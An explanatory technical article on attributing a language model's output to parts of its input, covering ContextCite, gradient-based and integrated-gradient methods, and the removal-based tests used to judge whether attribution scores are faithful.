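# Token and context attribution in large language models

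## What it means to attribute a model's output to its input

Token and context attribution is a group of methods for finding which parts of a language model's input led it to generate a particular piece of text. The input may contain a user's question, documents that a search system fetched, earlier turns of a conversation, or reasoning the model has just generated. A method gives each part an attribution score, which measures how much that part contributed. An engineer might use the scores to find out whether an invented fact in a summary came from a misread line of the document. A safety researcher might use them to find the part of a prompt that triggered a harmful reply.

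### How a model generates and scores text

A language model takes the text so far and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the example of "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. In English, most tokens are close to whole words, but a 12-word German title in the same textbook breaks into 27 tokens.

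The model first swaps each token for its embedding, a long list of numbers that represents that token. A transformer, the standard design for language models, then passes the embeddings through a stack of layers. Each layer updates the numbers at every position, partly by mixing in information from earlier positions (this mixing step is attention). From the final numbers at the last position, the model computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary. A logit is a raw score and can be any positive or negative number. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

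$$p(w) = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_{v} e^{z_v}}$$

Here $z_w$ is the logit of token $w$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. A token's probability therefore depends on the logits of all the other tokens as well as its own. A sentence in the input can raise the logit of "Paris" and still make "Paris" less likely, if it raises the logit of "Lyon" by more.

To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the input, and computes new probabilities for the next position. If it picks "all" in the textbook example, "the" comes next with probability 0.77. This loop is called autoregressive generation, and it makes everything the model has written so far part of the input for the next token.

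The probability of a whole response is the product of its tokens' probabilities. For "all the" that is 0.44 × 0.77, or about 0.34. Over hundreds of tokens such a product shrinks to almost nothing, so people work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. For a prompt $x$ and a response with tokens $y_1, \ldots, y_T$:

$$\log p(y_{1:T} \mid x) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

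where $y_{<t}$ stands for the response tokens before position $t$. To score a single sentence of the response, one adds up only that sentence's terms.

Generating a 300-token response takes about 300 forward passes, or runs of the model, but scoring an existing response takes only one. A transformer computes all positions in parallel, and each position yields its own prediction of the next token, as Jurafsky and Martin (2025) explain in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*. One can therefore feed in the prompt with the finished response attached and read off the probability the model gave to each token of the response. The experiments in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) use this method. They sample only at the start, to obtain a response, and do all later scoring by forcing the same tokens back through the model. Testing one paragraph of a prompt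 this way takes fairly little compute, since it only requires deleting the paragraph, running the model once more, and measuring how far the log-probability of the same response has fallen.

### Choosing a source and a target

The target is the piece of generated text that someone wants to explain, and a source is a part of the input that can receive credit for it. The person doing the attribution chooses both. *CONTEXTCITE* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) allows a source to be a document, a paragraph, a sentence or a word, and a target to be any unbroken run of tokens from the response.

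An example in *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry, 2025) shows how much depends on the choice. The model, Phi-3.5-mini, was given a report of an American football game and asked how long Neil Rackers' shortest field goal was. It answered 21 yards, then added that Rackers made three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. In the report, the 27-yard kick has a sentence mostly to itself, while the 21-yard and 25-yard kicks share a later sentence with a 2-yard touchdown run by Arian Foster.

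Suppose the target is the token "21" in the model's first sentence, and the sources are the sentences of the report. Removing the later sentence, which reports the 21-yard kick, should change the answer, because only the 27-yard kick remains. If the sentence about the 27-yard kick is removed instead, the answer should stay the same, because 21 is still the shortest distance. That sentence could easily get a score near zero, even though anyone checking the answer would have to read it.

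If the target is instead the model's second sentence, the 27-yard kick matters again, because the model has to get the number 27 from somewhere. If the report is split into single words, "21" can be scored separately from Foster's run. If the question also counts as a source, the word "shortest" probably gets a good share of the credit. If the model's own first sentence counts too, it will likely get some credit, because it already contains the "21" that the second sentence repeats.

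Context attribution is the common case in which the sources come only from material supplied with the question. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) defines it to cover retrieved documents, worked examples and dialogue history, and requires only that a method give each unit of context a real-valued score. The definition does not specify how to divide the context into units.

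### What is new compared with explaining a classifier

Many of these methods come from work on classifiers, models that sort an input into one of a few categories. A classifier that labels film reviews has a single output, and if there are only two labels, "why positive?" can only mean "why positive and not negative?" Jurafsky and Martin use a language model as a classifier by asking it to complete a statement about the sentiment of "I like Jackie Chan" and comparing the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. According to *TextGenSHAP* (2023), many early attempts to explain language models treated generation as a classification of the first token. Later methods, such as ContextCite, score complete responses.

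Attribution methods designed for classifiers fit language models badly, and one reason is the size of the vocabulary. At every step the model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and each choice settles grammar, tense and meaning together. *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) gives the example of GPT-2 continuing "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". A standard gradient method usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from". That word does matter, because it rules out verbs without "-ing", but it doesn't explain why the model chose "barking" over "walking". Yin and Neubig therefore asked why the model predicted one token instead of a particular alternative.

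There are also far more sources. In one ContextCite example, a question about the weather in Antarctica has a context of 98 sentences, so removing each in turn would take 98 forward passes for a single answer. Some models now accept hundreds of thousands of tokens, and at that length a separate pass for each token is impractical for most purposes.

The problem most specific to generation is that the model's output becomes its input. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives the example of a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If an analyst asks which of all the available tokens helped predict "noir", the French words before it deserve much of the credit, since they make an adjective likely. If the analyst asks which English word accounts for "noir", the answer should be "black". To get that answer, the analyst leaves the French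 words in the input but makes them ineligible for credit. The analyst can also ask which English words account for the whole French sentence. The same attribution method gives different scores for these three questions.

Nguyen measured the effect on 120 short factual questions, using the integrated gradients method on OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. When every token could receive attribution, the model's own earlier output received 29% of the total (ignoring plus and minus signs) and the question received 25%. The system prompt, the standing instructions before the question, received 10%. The other 36% went to formatting tokens that carry no content. Someone who read these scores as a measure of the prompt's influence would badly underrate the question, a mistake Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy.

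Scoring the model's own earlier output along with the prompt could mislead the engineer with the faulty summary. The words just before the invented fact would get most of the credit and the document little, so the engineer could conclude that the document had nothing to do with the error. But these scores measure the influence of all the preceding text, while the engineer wants to know which parts of the prompt mattered. When Nguyen excluded the model's own output, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, and nearly half of the top five were new.

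Attributions also depend on which number represents the output token. Nguyen explained the same tokens three times, using the logit, the probability and the log-probability. The prompt-token rankings for probability and log-probability had a correlation of only 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order, even though a higher probability always means a higher log-probability. The rankings differ because integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity over a series of partly blanked-out inputs, and the two quantities give those inputs different weights. These results come from one method applied to answers of at most 16 tokens, so the 29% figure can't be assumed to hold for long responses. The ambiguity behind that figure applies to any model that generates text token by token.

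### Causing a statement and supporting it

People use the word "attribution" for two different relations between a source and a statement. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023) calls them corroborative and contributive attribution. Corroborative attribution identifies sources that support the statement, for instance because they contain the same claim or imply it. The same sources would corroborate the statement regardless of which model wrote it.

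Contributive attribution identifies the sources that caused the model to write the target, so it needs a counterfactual about what the model would have done without a given source. Worledge and colleagues mainly had training data in mind, and their counterfactual was a model trained without that document. In an appendix, they suggested leaving the source out of the prompt instead. ContextCite uses this version, which takes far less compute to test because it replaces a training run with a forward pass.

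A passage can cause a statement without supporting it when a model misreads the passage, as Cohen-Wang and colleagues pointed out when they introduced ContextCite. Suppose Phi-3.5-mini had answered that Rackers' shortest field goal was 2 yards, having taken the number from Foster's touchdown run. The sentence about Foster's run would have caused that answer, since "2 yards" would be much less likely without it, but nothing in the report supports the answer. A corroborative method that worked perfectly would therefore return nothing, while a contributive method would return the sentence that the model misread, which is what someone trying to fix the error needs.

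A passage can also support an answer that the model would have given anyway from in-weight knowledge (what it learned in training). So even when a model cites a passage that fully backs its claim, the passage may have had no influence on the answer.

Attribution also depends on what counts as a changed output. Worledge and colleagues use the example of a model that gives the Moon's diameter as 3,475 kilometers. If removing a source led the model to write "3,475,000 meters", it would be making the same claim in different words. They proposed a test that compares meanings, which would give that source no credit. Methods that track the log-probability of the original wording, as ContextCite and most related methods do, could give it a lot of credit.

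### Methods, and what it means for one to be right

Contributive scores come from five main families of method:

- Gradient methods run the model backward from the target and measure how sensitive its score is to small changes in each token's embedding.
- Ablation methods remove, mask or replace sources and measure how the probability of the target changes.
- Shapley methods, which come from game theory, average the effect of adding a source over the different combinations of other sources that might already be present.
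- Attention methods use the weights with which the model mixes in information from earlier tokens, which the forward pass computes anyway.
- Self-explanation means asking the model what influenced its answer.

Tests of self-explanation show why it is hard to tell a good attribution from a bad one. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) includes a test in which a model has to name the part of a prompt that most affects its answer, which the researchers check by removing each part. One prompt is a word problem about how many hours two people need to finish a jigsaw puzzle. The model gave the correct answer, 1, in all five runs. It still answered 1 in four out of five runs when the researchers deleted the size of the puzzle and the speed of the two people, even though almost anyone would say that the answer came from those numbers.

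Perhaps the model guesses 1 by default when the prompt lacks the information it needs. If so, the numbers may have affected the output in the original prompt, and the removal test did not detect it. Five samples are too few to tell. Even an explanation that sounds obviously right can fail a test, either because the explanation is wrong or because the test is flawed.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, drew the distinction between plausibility and faithfulness that most of the field now uses. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the output. They argued that human judges can measure only plausibility, since a person who already knew how the model reached its answer wouldn't need the explanation.

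An explanation can also help people without being accurate. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would get better at spotting errors, but the highlights would not show which words the model relied on.

The worry is greater when a model explains its own output. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024) argued in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* that language models are good at plausible explanations because developers train them on vast amounts of human writing and then on human feedback. This training does not directly reward accurate accounts of the model's own computation.

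Jacovi and Goldberg doubted that any method would be perfectly faithful, and asked researchers to measure how faithful a method is for a given model, task or kind of input. Six years later, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness "an open validation problem". Researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly, so they rely on indirect tests, each with its own assumptions. The results of these tests can vary between tasks and models.

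## How attribution scores are tested

To test an attribution method, researchers usually remove some of the sources and check whether the probability of the same response changes as the scores predict. These tests differ mainly in which sources they remove.

### Top-k drop and the linear datamodeling score

The top-k drop is the fall in the target's log-probability after removal of the k highest-scoring sources:

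$$\text{Top-}k\text{ drop} = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{-k})$$

Here $Y$ is the target, $X$ is the full input, and $X_{-k}$ is the input without those $k$ sources. With natural logarithms, a drop of 2.3 means the target is about ten times less likely. If two methods explain the same response, the one with the larger drop has found the more influential sources. Cohen-Wang and colleagues reported drops for $k$ = 1, 3 and 5 when they tested ContextCite.

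The top-5 drop depends only on which five sentences rank highest, not on their order. In the Antarctica example, which has 98 sentences, a method could shuffle the other 93 and get the same drop.

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests all the scores together. Park and colleagues devised it in 2023 for tracing a model's behavior to its training data, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues applied it to context. One draws $m$ random ablations, each of which keeps some sources and removes the rest. The predicted effect of an ablation is the sum of the scores of the sources it keeps. LDS is the Spearman rank correlation $\rho$ between the measured probabilities of the target and the predicted effects:

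$$\text{LDS} = \rho\big(\{p(Y \mid X_{v_1}), \ldots, p(Y \mid X_{v_m})\},\ \{\tau \cdot v_1, \ldots, \tau \cdot v_m\}\big)$$

Here $\tau$ is the list of scores, $v_j$ has a 1 for each source that ablation $j$ keeps and a 0 for each one it removes, and $X_{v_j}$ is the input that remains.

Suppose a method gives three sources the scores 4, 1 and 0, and each of three ablations keeps two of the sources. The last two columns show two possible sets of measurements.

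| Sources kept | Predicted effect | Probability, case A | Probability, case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 5 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 and 3 | 4 | 0.7 | 0.95 |
| **LDS** | | **1** | **0.5** |

In case A, the probabilities have the same order as the predicted effects, so LDS is 1. In case B, keeping sources 1 and 3 gives the highest probability, but that ablation ranks second by predicted effect. Two ablations are each off by one rank, so Spearman's formula gives 1 − 6(1² + 0² + 1²) / (3(3² − 1)) = 0.5.

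LDS measures only whether the scores put the ablations in the right order. The scores 4, 3.9 and 0 would also get an LDS of 1 in case A, although they make source 2 almost as important as source 1. More ablations would reveal some such errors, but multiplying every score by ten never changes the result. LDS also depends on how much the ablations remove. If each source has a 50% chance of removal, a typical ablation removes about half the context, and the model may use the remaining sources differently than it did with the full context.

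### Comprehensiveness, sufficiency and deletion curves

Two older metrics come from text classification. DeYoung and colleagues defined them in *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of seven datasets in which human annotators had marked the evidence for each label. Comprehensiveness is how far the predicted label's probability falls when the top-scoring tokens are removed, and sufficiency is how far it falls when only those tokens are kept. Good attribution scores should produce a large fall in the first case and a small one in the second.

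Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, give the example of "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", which a model labels positive with probability 0.78. If only "gorgeous" and "seductive" remain, the probability is 0.72, so sufficiency (the drop in probability) is 0.06. The probability with no text is 0.50, so the full text adds 0.28. The two words preserve 0.22 of that, or 79%.

The two metrics can disagree about the same word. *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics* (Zhou and Shah, 2022) gives the example "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." The word "great" might be enough for a positive label by itself, but removing it would change little because the other two adjectives remain.

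Both numbers also depend on how many tokens count as "top-scoring", so Zhou and Shah average over every possible cut-off. For an input of $L$ words:

$$\text{comprehensiveness} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{-l})\big] \qquad \text{sufficiency} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\big[f(x) - f(x_{+l})\big]$$

where $f$ is the model's probability for its original prediction, $x_{-l}$ is the input without the $l$ top words, and $x_{+l}$ contains only those words.

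A deletion curve plots the same process. In *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, Walker and Ewetz (2025) replace the sentences of a prompt one after another with end-of-sequence tokens, starting with the highest-scoring sentence, and record the probability of the original output at each step. A smaller area under the curve is better. Suppose a prompt has two sentences and the probability starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1. If the first replacement lowers it to 0.2, the area is 0.35, but if it falls only to 0.8, the area is 0.65.

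Walker and Ewetz report two versions, RISE and MAS. RISE uses only the order of the scores, while MAS (magnitude aligned scoring) also accounts for whether the sizes of the scores match the sizes of the drops. Averaged comprehensiveness is the original probability minus the average height of the deletion curve, so good results on both comprehensiveness and the deletion curve are not much stronger evidence than a good result on one.

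These tests are harder to interpret for generated text. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) has the model write a new text after the removal, then uses a second model to judge whether the new text still implies the original sentence. Its metrics measure whether the original sentence's meaning survives, so high sufficiency and low comprehensiveness are good, the reverse of the usual convention. Removal had a limited effect under every method tested, because models can write plausible text from knowledge stored in their weights. Accurate attribution scores may therefore still produce a weak result if the model already knew the content.

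Nguyen adds that a test must remove only sources that were eligible for credit, and must measure the quantity that the scores explain, because a token's logit and its probability can move in opposite directions.

### Planted ground truth

Removal tests have no known right answer to compare the scores with. Researchers can create one by training a model to follow a rule they chose. Zhou and Shah randomly assigned labels to film reviews, so that the original words no longer predicted the label. They inserted a word such as "terrible" or "excellent" at the start or end of each review to match its new label. A model trained on these reviews can only do well by using the inserted word, so a good attribution method should rank that word first.

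Leave-one-out, which scores each word by the effect of removing it alone, placed the relevant words at the top every time. The size of the gradient, a measure of sensitivity, did so 91% of the time, and random scores did so 6% of the time. A harder version of the test changed about a quarter of the words, for instance by replacing "a", "an" and "the" with "a" for one label and "the" for the other. No method then placed more than 65% of the relevant words at the top. The model may account for part of that shortfall, because it could get the label right from a few of the planted words and ignore the rest.

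The planted rule may also be impossible for any attribution score to represent. If an inserted word appears only in the positive reviews, the model can recognize the negative ones by its absence, but a score can't credit a word that isn't in the text. A method that detects a crude rule in a retrained classifier may also fail on an ordinary chatbot.

Walker and Ewetz avoid retraining by adding "Unrelated sentence." between the sentences of math problems. Their coverage score is the fraction of the genuine sentences that receive between half and one and a half times an equal share of the credit. With four genuine sentences, each must receive between 12.5% and 37.5% to count. This assumes the model relies on them about equally. If it relied mostly on one, accurate attribution scores would get low coverage. Other researchers plant facts in the model's weights to test whether a method can distinguish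 knowledge stored there from information the model reads in its context.

### The unnatural-text objection

Removal tests assume that the target becomes less likely because the model has lost information. But deletion can leave text unlike anything in the training data, such as "gorgeous seductive" in place of a film review, and that alone may change the output. *AttributionLab* (2023) found evidence for this in image models built so that the correct attributions were known. Removal tests agreed substantially less with the true ranking of attribution methods when the altered images were unlike the training data.

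Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, tested attribution methods by replacing tokens instead of deleting them. A language model called the predictor labels a text, and an attribution method ranks the tokens by their importance to that label. The test masks the top 10% of tokens, and a second model, the editor, fills the gaps with words meant to push the predictor toward its second-choice label. If the label doesn't change, the test masks another 10%, up to 50%. With a more faithful method, the label should change after less masking.

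The predictor was Gemma-2b, a small open model, and a text counted as abnormal if it was less likely under that model than 99% of the original sentences. For the off-the-shelf, instruction-tuned version, deleting words from short film reviews produced abnormal text in 20% to 81% of cases, depending on the attribution method, and replacing them with placeholder tokens did so in more than 93%. The rate was below 3% for the two smaller editors and between 6% and 11% for the largest. Rankings of the attribution methods were also consistent across the editors, while the other ways of altering the text gave conflicting rankings.

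When Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh fine-tuned Gemma on the task, almost none of the altered text counted as abnormal, and all the tests gave similar rankings. The objection therefore seems most serious for general-purpose models, which most people use.

The attribution methods did poorly on the new test. With the fine-tuned model on film reviews, gradient size required about 33% masking, compared with 45% for random scores, while integrated gradients did no better than random. Integrated gradients used only five steps, which may have hurt its results. When the off-the-shelf model sorted news articles by topic, no method consistently beat random scores. These results cover only classification, and a weak editor could make a good method look bad.

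Basu and Chakraborty studied the same problem in 2026 with seven models of up to 8 billion parameters. They kept the highest-scoring 20% of tokens and either deleted the others or replaced them with tokens from other examples. They then measured the win rate, which is how often the kept tokens preserved the prediction better than random sets of the same size. For the attention scores of Llama-3.2 on a task about whether one sentence implies another, the win rate was 86% with deletion and 43% with replacement. On long film reviews, the same model's win rate was 71% with deletion and 92% with replacement. Most differences were much smaller, and only 5 of 28 comparisons crossed the 55% line that they treat as positive evidence.

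The replacement text keeps its original length, but "gorgeous a seductive an" is not natural English either. Replacement therefore can't settle which result is right when it disagrees with deletion, though agreement between them is reassuring. The comparison with random sets may be more useful, because deleting random tokens also makes text strange. In 18 of 56 English tests with deletion, the chosen tokens beat the random sets less than half the time, although some of these were near misses, such as 49.4%. In a separate test on reasoning steps, Llama-70B had a comprehensiveness of 0.96 on news topics but a win rate of only 36%, because removing almost anything damaged the output.

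Other researchers try to make the removal gentler. In "soft" tests, a token's score sets the chance that its embedding is kept, and embeddings that aren't kept are replaced with zeros. This also addresses the criticism in *Incorporating Attribution Importance for Improving Faithfulness Metrics* (2023) that the standard metrics treat all selected tokens as equally important. But Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, point out that a method with higher scores overall keeps more of the text and can look better for that reason alone. They raise each method's scores to a power chosen so that all methods keep the same expected share of tokens. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) replaces the answer in the text with a plausible alternative, but still deletes tokens to draw its curve.

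The objection is probably weaker when the sources are whole sentences from a long document, since the remaining text still reads as prose. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh didn't test that case.

### The circularity objection

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argued in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores* that a removal test is itself an attribution method. If so, the test measures how closely another method agrees with it, and will favor methods that alter the text in the same way as it does.

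Ju and colleagues showed this with three methods on a sentiment classifier. Leave-one-out did best when the test deleted words, with an average fall in probability of 0.541, against 0.477 for the runner-up. When the test replaced words with another model's predictions, Marg did best, and it computes its scores from such predictions. HEDGE, which scores a phrase by blanking out the rest of the sentence, came last in both tests but first when the test was changed to blank out the low-scoring words.

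For the top-1 drop, the advantage of leave-one-out is a mathematical certainty. Its score for source $i$ is

$$\tau_i = \log p(Y \mid X) - \log p(Y \mid X_{\setminus i})$$

where $X_{\setminus i}$ is the input without source $i$. This is exactly the top-1 drop that a method would get by ranking source $i$ first. Leave-one-out ranks the source with the largest value first, so no other method can beat it. Cohen-Wang and colleagues accordingly call it an "oracle" for this metric.

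The guarantee no longer holds at k = 2. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and a third adds a minor detail. Removing either of the first two alone changes nothing, so leave-one-out gives both a score of zero and ranks the third sentence first. Removing its top two sentences then takes out only one of the duplicates, so the fact remains in the context.

LDS favors a fitted linear surrogate for a different reason, which is that the surrogate is fitted to do nearly what LDS tests. ContextCite runs the model on random ablations and fits one weight per source, which becomes that source's score. The weights are chosen so that the sum for the kept sources, plus a constant, predicts the target's probability on a logit scale, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. LDS also takes random ablations, adds up the scores of the kept sources, and measures how well the sums rank the ablations by the target's probability.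 The logit scale doesn't affect the result because it preserves order. Gradients and attention weights are not fitted to ablations in this way. AT2, the method in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, is even closer to the test than ContextCite because its training directly maximizes a correlation between predicted and measured effects. A surrogate can still score poorly if it is fitted to too few ablations, because it can then predict new ones badly.

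Some methods have a similar advantage on other tests. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) points out that one metric checks whether the scores add up to the total change in the output, so methods whose formulas guarantee this pass automatically.

One reply is to accept the circularity. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define influence as the effect of removal, and openly use ablations as the ground truth for both training and testing AT2. On that definition, leave-one-out does best on the top-1 drop because it measures influence directly, and the useful question is how closely a method that needs less compute can match it. A high score then shows only that a method predicts the effects of removal, not that removal was the right definition of influence. Whether such tests suit a model's explanation of itself is a separate dispute.

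Zhou and Shah took this reply further and searched directly for the ranking of words with the best comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Their search reached a comprehensiveness of 0.740 on short film reviews, against 0.682 for the best existing method. The ranking also did about as well as existing methods on most other tests, which suggests that it was not just exploiting quirks of the metric.

Another reply is to use tests that a method cannot optimize for, such as planted ground truth, where the method has no access to which words matter. Removing words worked better on only some of these tests. Leave-one-out was perfect on single inserted words, but on the harder version with many changed words it found only 40% of them, against 50% for the size of the gradient. On comprehensiveness, the gradient had scored far lower, at 0.327 against 0.509. In Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh's rewriting test,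 the size of the gradient beat erasing tokens one at a time on film reviews with the fine-tuned model, but erasing did better on short reviews with the off-the-shelf model.

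## Gradients with respect to token embeddings

Removing sources one at a time takes one forward pass per source. A gradient method scores every token with one forward and one backward pass. This works as long as the effect of a small change to an embedding predicts the effect of a large one. Often it doesn't, and most of the methods below try to correct for that.

### From a logit to one score per token

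Take the football example again, with the token "21" as the target. One runs the model on the prompt and the response up to that point, and reads off the logit $z$ of "21". One then runs the model backward, which gives the derivative of $z$ with respect to every number in every token's embedding. If the embedding $e_t$ of token $t$ is a list of $d$ numbers, so is its gradient:

$$g_t = \frac{\partial z}{\partial e_t}$$

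Each list has $d$ entries, which may be about two thousand for a small model, so it still has to be reduced to a single score. There are two common ways to do this. The gradient norm $\lVert g_t \rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the gradient's squared entries. Gradient times input is the dot product $e_t \cdot g_t$, which multiplies each entry of the embedding by the matching entry of the gradient and adds the products.

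The two scores answer different questions. Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, prove that the norm gives the largest change in the logit that any small nudge of a fixed size to the embedding could cause. The dot product is a straight-line estimate of how much the logit would fall if the embedding shrank to zero. Three made-up tokens with two-number embeddings show how far apart the scores can be:

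| Token | Embedding | Gradient | Norm | Dot product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (2, −1) | (0.5, 3) | 3.04 | −2 |
| B | (4, 0) | (0.5, 0) | 0.5 | 2 |
| C | (1, 1) | (3, −3) | 4.24 | 0 |

The norm has no sign, so it doesn't show that A lowers the target's logit while B raises it. It also ignores the scale of the embedding. B gets a low norm because the model is not very sensitive to it, but B's embedding is long enough that shrinking it to zero would move the logit as far as shrinking A's. The dot product keeps the sign and the scale, but its positive and negative terms can cancel, so C gets a score of zero even though the model is most sensitive to it.

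Liu and colleagues use a hybrid score in their tests. They multiply the embedding and gradient entry by entry and then take the norm of the result, which keeps the scale but drops the sign. They call this score "Input × Gradient" too, so results published under that name don't always use the same score.

For a target of several tokens, one differentiates the sum of their log-probabilities, which still takes one backward pass. To score a sentence of the prompt, one can add up its tokens' dot products. (To ask why the model wrote "21" and not "27", one differentiates the difference between the two logits, which is the basis of contrastive gradients.)

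### Saturation and integrated gradients

When a function has saturated, its gradient can be zero even for an input that the output depends on. For example, $F(x) = \min(x, 1)$ rises with $x$ until it reaches 1 and then stays there. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so gradient times input is also 0, yet setting $x$ to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0. The same could happen in a language model that gives an answer a probability so close to 1 that slightly more or less evidence makes almost no difference.

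Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017, averages the gradient along a path instead of measuring it at one point. The path is a straight line from a baseline, an input meant to carry no information, to the actual input. With a baseline of 0, the slope of $F$ is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5. Multiplying this by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, the full change in the output.

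For an input $x$ and a baseline $x'$, the score of coordinate $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

where $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For text, the coordinates are the individual numbers in the embeddings, and a token's score is the sum over its own coordinates. All the scores together add up to the difference in output between the input and the baseline:

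$$\sum_i \text{IG}_i(x) = F(x) - F(x')$$

This property, called completeness, follows from the chain rule. At each point on the path, the rate at which $F$ changes is the sum, over all coordinates, of the partial derivative of $F$ times the coordinate's total change along the path. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change in $F$.

Integrated gradients can also credit some duplicate evidence, which leave-one-out scores at zero. If $F(x_1, x_2) = \min(x_1 + x_2, 1)$ and both inputs are 1, the plain gradient is zero for both, but integrated gradients from a baseline of zero gives each 0.5.

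In practice, one approximates the integral by averaging the gradient at perhaps 20 to 50 points, each of which takes a forward and a backward pass. Completeness helps check the approximation, because any gap between the sum of the scores and $F(x) - F(x')$ is numerical error. It doesn't show that the baseline was sensible, since the scores add up correctly for any baseline.

### Points that are not words

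An image faded partway to black is still a picture, but a point halfway between the embedding of "good" and a vector of zeros usually isn't the embedding of any token. Integrated gradients also moves all the token embeddings at once, so the model has to process whole sequences of such points, which didn't occur in its training.

The baseline has a similar problem. Common choices are a zero vector and the padding token, which developers use to fill short texts up to a standard length. The model wasn't trained to treat either as the absence of a word. Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, points out that an untrained padding embedding could happen to be close to that of a word with a definite meaning. Sinha Roy and Kundu (2024), in *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients*, measured a model's output when the whole input was a baseline. The output should have been close to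 zero. It was 1.12 for 100 padding tokens and 0.07 for 100 mask tokens, which stand for missing words in the training of models such as BERT.

Liu and colleagues traced the effect in a generative model, Llama-3.2 1B. In one of their prompts, the gradient norm for the predicted word "liberal" was highest at "Columbia". Integrated gradients from a zero baseline instead gave the highest scores to the first few tokens, and "Columbia" no longer stood out. When the researchers plotted the gradients along the path, almost all the sensitivity near the baseline was to tokens at the start of the text. They attribute this to attention sinks, the tendency of transformers to attend heavily to the earliest tokens, whatever they are. The gradients near the baseline were also large, so they dominated the average. Halfway along the path, function words such as "and" often scored highest. This analysis covers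 one prompt, but it offers a plausible reason for the weak results of integrated gradients in some of the tests described earlier.

### Repairing the path and the baseline

Sanyal and Ren (2021), in *Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models*, replaced the straight line with a path that stays close to real words. Starting from the word to be scored, their method (DIG) searches the nearest words in the vocabulary for an "anchor". It then adjusts any coordinate of the anchor that doesn't lie between the word and the baseline, and uses the result as the next point on the path. The search continues from the anchor until the path has enough points. The score is a sum over these unevenly spaced points $x^1, \ldots, x^m$:

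$$\text{DIG}_i(x) \approx \sum_{k} \frac{\partial F(x^k)}{\partial x_i}\,\big(x_i^{k+1} - x_i^k\big)$$

The points are near real words but don't match them exactly because of the adjustment. On a set of short film reviews, the average distance to the nearest word fell from 0.344 to 0.229 for the classifier DistilBERT. Across three classifiers and three sets of film reviews, Sanyal and Ren reported better results than integrated gradients and other gradient methods in eight of nine settings.

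Enguehard's method, Sequential Integrated Gradients (SIG), keeps the straight line but moves only one word at a time, with the rest of the sentence fixed. The baseline for word $i$ is the original sentence with that word replaced by the mask token. Sinha Roy and Kundu also use the mask token, but return to a path near real words. Their method (UDIG) places evenly spaced points on the straight line and picks a word close to each, which keeps the path close to the line. The scores should sum to the change in output. For BERT on long film reviews, the median gap between the two fell from 110% with DIG to 15% with UDIG.

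The table shows results for DistilBERT on the short film reviews. Gradient times input, which needs no baseline, scored 0.112 on comprehensiveness and 0.375 on sufficiency in each of the first two sets of tests, so the figures look comparable across papers.

| Method | Baseline | Tested by | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | Padding | Sanyal and Ren | 0.248 | 0.275 |
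| DIG | Padding | Sanyal and Ren | 0.310 | 0.237 |
| Integrated gradients | Mask | Enguehard | 0.445 | 0.151 |
| DIG | Mask | Enguehard | 0.384 | 0.167 |
| SIG | Mask | Enguehard | 0.473 | 0.099 |
| UDIG | Mask | Sinha Roy and Kundu | 0.389 | 0.165 |

The baseline seems to matter much more than the path. Changing the baseline from padding to the mask token raised the comprehensiveness of ordinary integrated gradients by almost 0.2. The path through near-words raised comprehensiveness by 0.06 with a padding baseline and lowered it by the same amount with a mask baseline. In Enguehard's tests, the straight line beat DIG on comprehensiveness in all nine combinations of model and dataset. UDIG's advantage is less clear than it looks in the original paper. The integrated gradients scores there on these reviews match the earlier ones for a padding baseline, so the comparison changes both the path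 and the baseline.

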